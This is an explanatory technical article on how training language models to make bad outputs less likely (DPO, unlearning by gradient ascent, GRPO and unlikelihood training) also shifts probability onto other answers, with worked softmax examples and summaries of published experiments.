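# Side effects of training language models away from bad outputs

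## What it means to lower the probability of an output

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a huge body of existing text. They then adjust it, because a model that only imitates internet text will also insult people, recite private data and explain how to make poisons. Part of this adjustment is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the model good answers and raises their probability. Much safety training also uses examples of bad outputs to lower the probability that the model produces them.

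Lowering the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others, because all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and their probabilities must add up to one. These side effects are often harmless or even useful. But researchers have also seen good answers become less likely along with bad ones, and models produce gibberish after training meant to make them forget something.

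### From scores to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-word prediction with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of being the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again to get a new distribution.

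The network does not compute these probabilities directly. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and multiplies that list by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. A function called the softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. In the example, "all" is more likely than "the" because its logit is about 0.29 higher.

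Suppose, for simplicity, that these four words are the whole vocabulary and that a training step lowers only the logit of "all", by about 1.02. The probability of "all" halves to 0.22, and the probabilities of the other three rise to 0.46, 0.21 and 0.11 to make up the difference. The most likely word is now "the", although no training example showed that "the" was the right word. A real training step also changes the other logits, so the probabilities would differ from these, but they would still sum to one.

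### The log-probability of a whole answer

An answer is a chain of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here is a refusal of three tokens with invented probabilities, leaving out the marker that ends the answer:

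| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| can't | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| help | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | −1.02 |

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, just as the probabilities of all possible next tokens do. The total is divided among the possible first tokens, each of those shares is divided among the possible second tokens, and so on until every answer has ended. If training cuts "can't" from 0.80 to 0.10 in the table, the answer loses most of its probability to other answers that begin with "I". If training instead lowers the probability of the opening "I", every answer that begins with it becomes less likely, including refusals that the training wasn't meant to affect.

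Long answers have tiny probabilities even when the model produces them readily. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of roughly 4 in 10²⁰, or a log-probability of about −45. Papers therefore mostly report changes in log-probability. A fall of 1 divides the probability by 2.7, and a fall of 5 divides it by almost 150.

Training changes these numbers through a loss, a quantity that the optimizer reduces by making many small adjustments to the parameters. In SFT, the loss is the negative log-probability of the example answer. Its minimum is zero, reached when the model gives that answer a probability of one. The simplest negative update flips the sign and minimizes the log-probability of a bad answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out two problems with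 this objective. It has no lower bound, since a log-probability can fall forever, and it doesn't specify an answer to replace the bad one. They use "negative learning" for any part of a training objective that reduces the likelihood of selected outputs, so the term covers methods that otherwise look quite different.

### Four kinds of training that contain negative updates

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced *unlikelihood training* in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition. When their ordinary model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Unlikelihood training lists "negative candidates" at each position, such as words that have already occurred, and adds a loss of $-\log(1-p)$ for each candidate with probability $p$. The loss is 2.3 at a probability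 of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.01, so the penalty shrinks as the candidate becomes less likely. The token-level version also keeps the usual loss term that raises the probability of the correct next token.

*Direct preference optimization (DPO)* trains on pairs. For a prompt $x$ there is a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize the average over all pairs of

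$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from the end of SFT. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how closely the method ties the model to the reference. The expression in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much the preferred response has gained on the dispreferred one since training began. Each step pushes the log-probability of $y^+$ up and that of $y^-$ down, with a common weight that is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

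*Unlearning by gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to raise the prediction loss on unwanted text, called the forget set. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) used it to erase memorized passages and reported little or no general degradation in larger models. Yao, Xu and Liu applied it to harmful answers in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023). They favored it because nobody has to write good examples, and the bad ones it needs are easy to collect from user reports and deliberate probing. They accepted that the model might answer a harmful prompt with nonsense. The method has no built-in stopping point, and training too long can cause collapse, a rapid loss of general ability.

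*Reinforcement learning* lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and raises or lowers their probability according to the score. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems to study the simplest scheme, in which a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. A popular algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead compares answers with each other. It samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*). If two of eight answers are correct, with scores of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. That negative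 weight pushes down every token of a wrong answer equally, including the tokens of any sound reasoning in it.

### Constructed negatives

A constructed negative is a bad output that someone has written, edited, sampled or selected so that training can make it less likely. For example, if a user asks for help forging a doctor's prescription, the preferred response is a refusal, perhaps with a suggestion to see a doctor, and the constructed negative is a compliant answer that explains which details to copy. SFT would use only the refusal, DPO would use both responses, and gradient ascent would use only the compliant answer. Reinforcement learning would not need the prepared pair, because it would penalize whatever compliant answers the model generated.

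Developers get negative examples in different ways. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), the model in training wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and a second model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Such examples are called on-policy because they come from the model being trained, while off-policy examples come from elsewhere. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and dispreferred responses from a sibling with 0.6 billion, on the theory that models learn from the difference in quality. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a dedicated model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

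### Three kinds of damage and how to measure them

Damage to the *preferred response itself* is the easiest to detect, by comparing its log-probability before and after training. Deng and colleagues did this for single GRPO updates, resetting the model for each question and averaging the change over the correct answers. For DPO, the standard code that Lambert reproduces already computes a separate value for each response, for logging only. Likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely while the loss improves, is visible when a developer plots these two values separately but not when they plot only the margin.

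A lower log-probability for one refusal may not matter, however, if an equally good refusal takes its place. The important effect is then on other answers to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", and often found that the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. To catch such shifts in safety training, researchers give the model a set of unsafe prompts and measure its refusal rate, the share it declines. Pass@k is a comparable measure in mathematics, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Zhu and colleagues found that training that only rewarded correct answers raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@k at large *k*, a decline that Pass@1 alone would have missed. It occurred because the model had lost some of its alternative routes to a solution.

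The widest damage is to *unrelated prompts and skills*. Researchers often check for it by measuring perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The refusal in the table above has a perplexity of 1.4, while a model guessing evenly among 50 tokens would have a perplexity of 50. Perplexity is a poor measure of whether answers are useful, so researchers add benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The refusal rate on harmless prompts is also informative, because a high rate indicates over-refusal.

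These measures can give conflicting results. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested models on MMLU, repetitiveness and win rate against the original model, where 0.5 means that the answers are as good as before. The unlearning method RMU preserved performance on the retain set (the data whose knowledge should survive) very well, but its win rate was only 0.37, so checking the retain set alone would have missed the decline in answer quality.

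### Why the training loss does not show the damage

The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through their margin, so, as Razin and colleagues note, it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −42, and training takes them to −45 and −60. The margin, measured relative to the reference model, has grown from 0 to 13. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.24, even though the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely. The loss also has no term for any other response or prompt.

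The loss in GRPO is even less informative. Subtracting the group average makes the weights sum to zero, so if the answers in a group have equal length, the main part of the objective is zero at the start of every update, regardless of how good the model is.

Gradient ascent aims to raise the loss on the forget set, but Yao and colleagues found that this loss did not track the behaviour they wanted to remove. After about 200 batches, the loss on harmful examples had climbed to around 60, yet their model still gave harmful answers. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which time it was producing nonsense in reply to harmless questions as well. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) applied several unlearning methods to small classifiers of handwritten digits, matching the forget loss for each method to that of a model retrained without the unwanted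 data. The resulting classifiers still differed widely in how often they recognized the digits they should have forgotten. Digit classifiers are very different from language models, but the comparison removes the objection that Yao and colleagues had not pushed the loss to the right value.

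## Where the removed probability goes

The example with "all", "the", "your" and "that" lowered only one logit, so the other three words gained in proportion to the probability they already had. A real gradient step changes all the logits, because each of them affects the penalized word's probability through the softmax. A step against one bad token can therefore make good tokens less likely too, while the token that was already most likely gains the probability they lose.

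### One step against one token

Consider one position in a text, where token $v$ has the logit $z_v$ and the probability $p_v$. Training penalizes token $a$, whose log-probability is

$$\log p_a = z_a - \log\sum_{u} e^{z_u}$$

A gradient step moves each logit in proportion to its effect on this quantity. Raising $z_a$ increases the first term at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of $p_a$, for a net effect of $1-p_a$. Raising any other logit $z_v$ affects only the second term, and so lowers $\log p_a$ at a rate of $p_v$. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_a$ therefore makes these changes:

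$$\Delta z_a = -\eta\,(1-p_a), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq a$$

The penalized token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises by $\eta$ times that other token's probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest increase. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuition for this. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a small rise in the largest logit increases the denominator more than the same rise in any other logit, which makes it the most efficient indirect way to reduce the penalized token's probability.

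The rule also applies outside preference training. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives it for reinforcement learning, where the step is multiplied by the sampled answer's score and a negative score produces the changes above. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) gives a version for GRPO in which every increase is also multiplied by the current probability of the penalized token. Because this factor is the same for all the alternatives, the likeliest one still gains the most.

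Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and $\eta$ is 1. Penalizing the 0.01 token changes the logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Each new probability is the old one times the exponential of its logit change, divided by the total of these products, which is 1.756. The table also gives the results of penalizing two of the other tokens instead.

| Starting probability | After penalizing the 0.01 token | After penalizing the 0.20 token | After penalizing the 0.70 token |
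|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.595 |
| 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.280 |
| 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Penalizing the 0.01 token lowered its probability by only 0.008, yet the top token gained 0.103. More than nine-tenths of that gain came from two unpenalized tokens. If the step had lowered only the bad token's logit, by the same 0.99, the top token would have reached just 0.704. Penalizing the 0.20 token also lowers the probability of unpenalized tokens, so the problem isn't confined to very rare tokens. But penalizing the 0.70 token makes all three alternatives more likely.

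A short formula separates these cases. When the step is small, the log-probability of an unpenalized token changes by

$$\Delta \log p_v \approx \eta\left(p_v + p_a - \sum_u p_u^2\right)$$

The sum of the squared probabilities measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals 1 when one token has all the probability, and 1 divided by the vocabulary size when all tokens are equally likely. Here it is 0.54. A token gains probability only if its own probability plus the penalized token's exceeds this sum. When the penalized token has a probability of 0.01, only the 0.70 token gains. When the penalized token has more than half of the probability, every alternative gains, however unlikely it is.

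Even then, the alternatives don't gain in proportion to their starting probabilities. In the last column, the 0.20 token's share of the probability outside the penalized token rises from 66.7% to 69.2%, while the other two tokens' shares fall. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a single step of this kind never makes the distribution among the unpenalized tokens more even, as measured by entropy. If those tokens all start with the same probability, the entropy stays the same.

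### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this concentration of probability the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Their proofs concern multi-class logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. Each input has a fixed vector of features, and training changes only the matrix that turns features into logits. The step derived above is exact for this model, with $\eta$ equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector.

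Ren and Sutherland prove that a negative update on a single label makes that label less likely and makes the most likely of the remaining labels more likely. The penalized label's logit falls while all the others rise. The logit of the most likely remaining label rises at least as much as any other, so its probability grows relative to the penalized label's and doesn't shrink relative to any other label's. Ren and Sutherland describe the removed probability as "largely" squeezed into this label, but they prove only that its probability increases. If all labels start out equally likely, the unpenalized ones gain equally.

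Ren and Sutherland also describe three trends:

- Likely labels tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked, and in extreme cases every label except the top one loses.
- The effect is stronger when the penalized label was already unlikely.

For small steps, the formula above accounts for all three trends. A token with a larger $p_v$ does better, a more concentrated distribution raises the threshold that each token has to exceed, and a smaller $p_a$ makes that threshold harder to exceed. For steps of any size, Ren and Sutherland support the trends with approximate arguments and simulations, and they say the first trend might not be guaranteed.

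Ren and Sutherland simulated negative updates on models with 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, penalizing one spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a model that was confident in classes 5 to 11. Penalizing class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Penalizing class 42 in the same model, where it had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered all the others, including the fairly likely classes 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) repeated these simulations in *Gradient-Gated DPO* and saw the same pattern.

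Language models often meet the conditions for strong squeezing. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and after pretraining a handful of them usually have most of the probability at any position. Negatives that a person or another model wrote often contain tokens that have low probability under the model being trained. Negatives sampled from the model itself tend to be more likely, so penalizing them is more like penalizing class 11 than class 42.

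### Evidence from preference training

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in DPO using six small open models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They randomly drew 5,000 training pairs from each of two datasets of paired answers, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of a fixed set of responses throughout training. The set included the preferred and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts, an unrelated English sentence and strings of shuffled words.

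All of these responses lost probability during DPO. The preferred response's probability first rose and then fell, but it always fell more slowly than the dispreferred one's, so the margin kept growing. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the preceding tokens at each position in the preferred response, and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data). During SFT, the log-probability of the preferred response itself had risen less, from −130 to −90.

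For a 100-token answer with the same top probability at every position, a rise in log-probability from −113 to −63 would mean that the top probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53 and the combined share of all other tokens fell from 0.68 to 0.47. If those other tokens all lost probability in proportion, a response made entirely of them would drop by about 37 in log-probability. A moderate sharpening at each position is therefore enough to make whole responses vastly less likely.

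The increase in the sum shows that the model's predictions became more peaked along the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland call the measurement greedy decoding, but it always takes the context from the preferred response, whereas ordinary greedy decoding feeds each chosen token back into the model. The sum is therefore not the log-probability of any answer the model would write, and the top tokens may not even form a grammatical sentence. Ren also found the increase when the context was a string of random words, so the sharpening wasn't limited to text that resembled the training data.

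Another comparison helps separate the effects of negative updates from those of further training in general. Ren and Sutherland trained a model with SFT for ten epochs, then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. The probabilities of most responses immediately began to fall much faster, including those of the shuffled words, which resemble neither the preferred nor the dispreferred response, so updates on either should have little direct effect on them. The falls were also steeper after ten epochs of SFT than after one. That fits the trend for peaked distributions, although longer SFT also changes the starting point of every curve. Training first on both responses, which makes the dispreferred one more likely before DPO begins, weakened the concentration of probability.

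Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after preference training. If the same few tokens have most of the probability at every step, the model is more likely to get stuck in a loop. One of their models repeatedly thanked the user within a single answer.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Mouiche and Bahi trained several models with ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH. In Pythia-410M, the log-probability of the top choices rose by 5.85, while that of preferred responses fell by 11.90, dispreferred responses by 26.35 and unrelated responses by 27.55. Unrelated responses thus fell slightly more than the dispreferred ones that training was meant to suppress. In two larger models of similar size, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 6.24 (Qwen1.5-7B) and by only 0.06 (LLaMA-7B). But dispreferred responses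 in LLaMA-7B fell by just 0.88, so the model may have avoided a larger drop in preferred responses mainly because training barely changed it.

A drop in the probability of dispreferred responses does not by itself establish squeezing. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a reward of −14.2 for dispreferred responses, where the reward is a scaled change in log-probability since the start of training. The reward for preferred responses stayed within 0.08 of zero. The paper calls this pattern consistent with squeezing, but its training objective includes an SFT term to hold up the probability of the preferred response, which would also be expected to produce this pattern. Finding where the probability went would require measuring the probability of the top tokens or of other responses.

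A more serious difficulty is that DPO pairs each negative update with a positive update on the preferred response, which Razin and colleagues argue counteracts the squeezing. They are right when both updates apply to the same context with equal strength. The positive update raises the preferred token's logit by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is that token's probability, and lowers every other token's logit by $\eta$ times that other token's probability. Combined with the negative update, this raises the preferred token's logit by $\eta$, lowers the dispreferred token's by $\eta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the 0.20 token in the example is preferred and the 0.01 token dispreferred, the top token loses probability, and the four probabilities become 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003.

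The cancellation is exact only while the two responses share a context. After they diverge, the model predicts each token from different preceding text, so the positive update at one position no longer offsets the negative update at another. Ren tested whether squeezing can then build up, using a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. The preferred and dispreferred sequences were random and equally long. Training on preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter, because the random targets raised the probability of different tokens. Adding negative updates of equal strength made the predictions more peaked, because every negative update in a given context raises the probability of whichever token is currently most likely.

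This toy result shows that pairing doesn't necessarily prevent squeezing, but not how much squeezing contributes to the fall in the probability of preferred responses in a real language model. Razin and colleagues attribute that fall to similarities between the preferred and rejected responses in the model's hidden embeddings. Ren and Sutherland see no contradiction between the two accounts, but leave the interaction of positive and negative updates to future work.

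### How an update reaches other prompts

So far the penalized token and the tokens that gain or lose have all belonged to the same context. Training on one prompt also affects others, because they share parameters. Ren and Sutherland describe this influence with a product of three terms. If the model makes one update on prompt $x_u$ with the label $y_u$, the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens after another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

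$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

The product is easiest to follow from right to left:

- The residual $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training prompt. For a negative update, $-\eta\,\mathcal{G}$ is the list of logit changes derived above, such as +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99.
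- The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ measures similarity as the network computes it. It compares how the logits at the two prompts respond to changes in each parameter. If they depend on the same parameters in the same way, the kernel is large and the update carries over. If they depend on different parameters, almost nothing carries over.
- The softmax term $\mathcal{A}$ turns the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability. It subtracts their average, weighted by the current probabilities at the second prompt, because only differences between logits matter.

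For a whole answer, the influence is a sum over its token positions, each with its own context. DPO adds one such sum for the preferred response and subtracts another for the dispreferred one.

In a model that trains only its output matrix, the kernel reduces to a single number, the dot product of the two hidden embeddings. If both embeddings have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5, half of each logit change reaches the second prompt. Suppose the same four tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05 there. Penalizing the 0.01 token at the first prompt changes them to about 0.365, 0.474, 0.135 and 0.026. The most likely token at the second prompt becomes less likely, while the one that was most likely at the first prompt becomes more likely. The penalized token loses almost half of its probability, even though it may be a good word in the new context.

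The decomposition holds for any network with well-behaved gradients, as long as the step is small. The error grows with the square of the learning rate. To reason about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. Over 1,000 epochs, the size of the kernel changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed roughly the same. Computing the kernel for a language model would take too much computation, so they instead estimated a lower bound on its size from observed changes in log-probability. That bound was relatively stable during both SFT and DPO.

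A training step on a 4 raised the digit classifier's probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, and hardly changed its predictions for images of a 0. In the language models, the probability of ChatGPT's rephrasings of preferred responses fell more slowly during DPO than that of its rephrasings of dispreferred ones, although neither kind occurred in training. SFT on one prompt's answer even raised the probability of giving that answer to unrelated prompts. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain hallucinations in which a model answers one question with material from another.

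The texts a network treats as similar aren't always the ones a person would. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one text by ChatGPT strongly affected the probabilities of other texts by ChatGPT, whatever their meaning. Rephrasings that kept a response's format but changed its meaning usually had higher probabilities than those that kept the meaning but changed the format. Ren and Sutherland take this as a sign that format may matter more than meaning during SFT.

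### Which skills should be most exposed

Ren concludes from the decomposition that how far a badly placed negative update spreads to another prompt depends on how severe the squeezing is at the training prompt, how similar the two prompts are, and how confident the model already is on the other prompt. This leads to predictions about skills that the training examples don't cover. The experiments didn't test these predictions, because they measured the probabilities of selected answers and, as Ren points out, a change in a model's confidence is not the same as a change in its abilities.

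The model's answers to harmless requests should change most when those requests resemble the training prompts in wording or form. If training penalizes an answer that begins "Sure, here are the steps" after a request for help with forgery, the same opening should become less likely after a request for help with a tax form. Answers about how to kill a stuck computer process may also get worse, since the question shares vocabulary with violent requests. Arithmetic and translation should be affected less, but may still be affected somewhat if every prompt uses the same chat format.

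Damage should also be greater when the negatives are unlikely. In the four-token example, the logit changes from penalizing the 0.01 token have a combined length of 1.23 (the square root of the sum of their squares), compared with 0.37 for the 0.70 token. With the same learning rate and kernel, the unlikely negative therefore shifts the model's outputs on other prompts more than three times as much.

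Skills that the model has barely mastered should be more fragile than ones where it is nearly certain. If the right token has a probability of 0.99 and its nearest rival 0.01, lowering the right token's logit by 0.5 relative to its rival's reduces its probability only to about 0.984. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the same change reduces it to about 0.397 and reverses the ranking. Small losses also accumulate over long outputs, such as programs and proofs. Lowering the log-probability of each correct token by 0.001 makes a correct answer of 1,000 tokens about 2.7 times less likely.

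We can't predict from the kernel's size alone whether a particular skill will get worse. In a full network, the kernel is a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so it can redirect a push as well as weaken it, raising tokens at the second prompt that gained nothing at the first. Ren lists this as a limitation, because most of the analysis uses only the size of the matrix. Training is likely to change a skill with a large kernel, but we have to test the skill to find out whether it gets better or worse.

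## Unlikelihood training and its small measured cost

Unlikelihood training largely avoids the strong side effects of penalizing unlikely tokens, because the penalty's effect on a token weakens as the model gives that token less probability. From 2019, researchers used it, mostly on small models, to reduce repetition, contradictions and translations into the wrong language. They usually measured only a small loss in ordinary performance, but the loss grew when they penalized more tokens or gave the penalty more weight.

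### How the push fades

Raising the logit of a penalized token $a$ increases the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p_a)$, at a rate of $p_a$. Raising the logit of another token $v$ takes probability away from $a$, and so reduces the loss at a rate of $p_a p_v/(1-p_a)$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore makes these changes:

$$\Delta z_a = -\eta\,p_a, \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}\,p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq a$$

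A plain gradient-ascent step changes the logit of the penalized token $a$ by $-\eta(1-p_a)$ and the logit of every other token $v$ by $+\eta p_v$. Unlikelihood training multiplies these changes by $p_a/(1-p_a)$. When $p_a$ is 0.5, this factor is 1, so the two methods make the same update. When $p_a$ is 0.01, the factor is about 0.0101, so the unlikelihood update is 99 times smaller.

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, one plain step against the 0.01 token raised the top token to 0.803. An unlikelihood step of the same size raises it only to 0.701. The removed probability still goes to the top token, but the step removes very little.

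When a token's probability is above 0.5, unlikelihood lowers its logit more than gradient ascent does. At a probability of 0.99 and with $\eta = 1$, gradient ascent lowers the logit by 0.01, while unlikelihood lowers it by 0.99. This matters for wrong answers that the model is confident about, because most of their tokens have probabilities near one, and many of those tokens are sound.

In the token-level objective, the usual term for the correct next token changes where the removed probability goes. If the penalty has a weight of $\alpha$, the logit of every token that is neither correct nor penalized changes by

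$$-\eta\,p_v\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}\right)$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is a decrease whenever the penalized token has a probability below 0.5, as Welleck and colleagues point out. If the 0.20 token in the example is correct and training penalizes the 0.01 token, the top token's logit falls by 0.69, so the squeezing effect does not occur at that position.

### Where the negatives come from

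The token-level negatives are all the words that have already occurred, except the one that comes next. If the text so far is "the cat chased the dog and the" and the next word is "dog", the negatives are "the", "cat", "chased" and "and". "Cat" would have been a reasonable continuation, but the method still penalizes it. The method needs no labels, and it discourages common words, since these are likely to have occurred already.

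A long passage can supply hundreds of negatives at a single position. Unlikelihood training lowers each negative's logit in proportion to its probability, and these probabilities sum to at most 1. With $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set to 1, the direct logit reductions for 500 negatives total at most 1, compared with at least 499 under plain gradient ascent.

The sequence-level loss takes its negative examples from the model's own output, so they are on-policy. The model reads 50 words and continues for 100 more, always choosing the most likely next word. The loss then penalizes each word that belongs to an n-gram (a run of *n* words) that has already appeared in the continuation. About half of the updates apply this penalty, and the rest repeat the earlier token-level training.

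### Repetition in Wikipedia articles

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. The table gives their results on test articles. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that were duplicates.

| Training | Repetition | Perplexity | Correct next-word predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 | 39.5% |
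| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.91 | 39.0% |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.42 | 39.9% |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 | 39.5% |
| Human text | 0.6% | – | – |

The token-level loss raised perplexity by 5%, so the average log-probability of a word in real text fell by about 0.05. The sequence-level loss reduced repetition more and slightly improved perplexity. However, it was applied during 1,500 extra updates to a finished model, and some of those were ordinary training updates, which may explain the improvement.

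Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. Compared with the ordinary model, they preferred the model with both losses in 82% of comparisons, the model with only the sequence-level loss in 71%, and the model with only the token-level loss in 57%. The 57% result came from just 30 comparisons and is not statistically significant. The ordinary model did better when it used nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most likely ones. Crowdworkers then preferred the model with both losses in only 59% of comparisons, which is also not significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred that model in 83%.

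In another experiment, the side effects depended on how many words training penalized. Welleck and colleagues penalized randomly chosen words in the model's continuations instead of repeated ones. With 10% of the words penalized, repetition on the validation articles fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, and perplexity stayed about the same (24.6 before and 24.3 after). With 90% penalized, perplexity rose to 26.5, repetition didn't improve, and the number of different words in the continuations halved, from 10,600 to 5,300.

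Results for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, are mixed. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the medium version on the same articles. Sequence-level unlikelihood cut repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it only to 46.0%. Perplexity fell from 20.75 to 18.49 with unlikelihood, but to 15.82 with ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this gap is probably because the unlikelihood run included less ordinary training. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) repeated the comparison on medium GPT-2 with their own settings and found a lower test perplexity with sequence-level unlikelihood (13.27) than with ordinary fine-tuning (13.83).

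### Contradictions and malicious replies in dialogue

A program can easily find repeated words. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the loss to contradictions, using a dataset of sentence pairs labeled for whether the second is consistent with the first. Training raised the probability of consistent sentences and penalized every token of contradictory ones.

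Before unlikelihood training, the dialogue model favoured contradictions over neutral replies, with a perplexity of 12.5 for contradictions and 36.7 for neutral replies, perhaps because a contradiction often reuses most of the words of the sentence it contradicts. After training, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9, and the model ranked a neutral reply above a contradictory one in 78% of cases, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

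The effect of unlikelihood training on a reply depended on the context, so the model had not simply learned to avoid certain sentences. When the speaker dislikes running, training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9. When Li and colleagues changed the context so that the speaker likes running, training lowered the perplexity of the same reply from 26.2 to 3.1.

Some good replies did become less likely. For a noisier set of consistent replies, Li and colleagues matched each reply to the first sentence by that sentence's labels instead of taking both from the same conversation. Their perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6, which makes a typical ten-token reply about 66 times less likely, even though training had raised the probability of similar examples. In a second experiment with full conversations, such replies became slightly more likely, with perplexity falling from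 23.3 to 21.5. The comparison model had not trained on the consistency dataset, so the penalty may not be the only reason for either change.

Li and colleagues also penalized words that the model used more often than people do, and perplexity rose with the weight of the penalty. It was 11.4 at a weight of 1, the same as without the penalty, then 11.9 at 10, 12.5 at 100 and 14.4 at 1,000. Only the largest weight, which raised perplexity by 26%, brought the share of very common words down from 49% in the original model to the human level of 40%.

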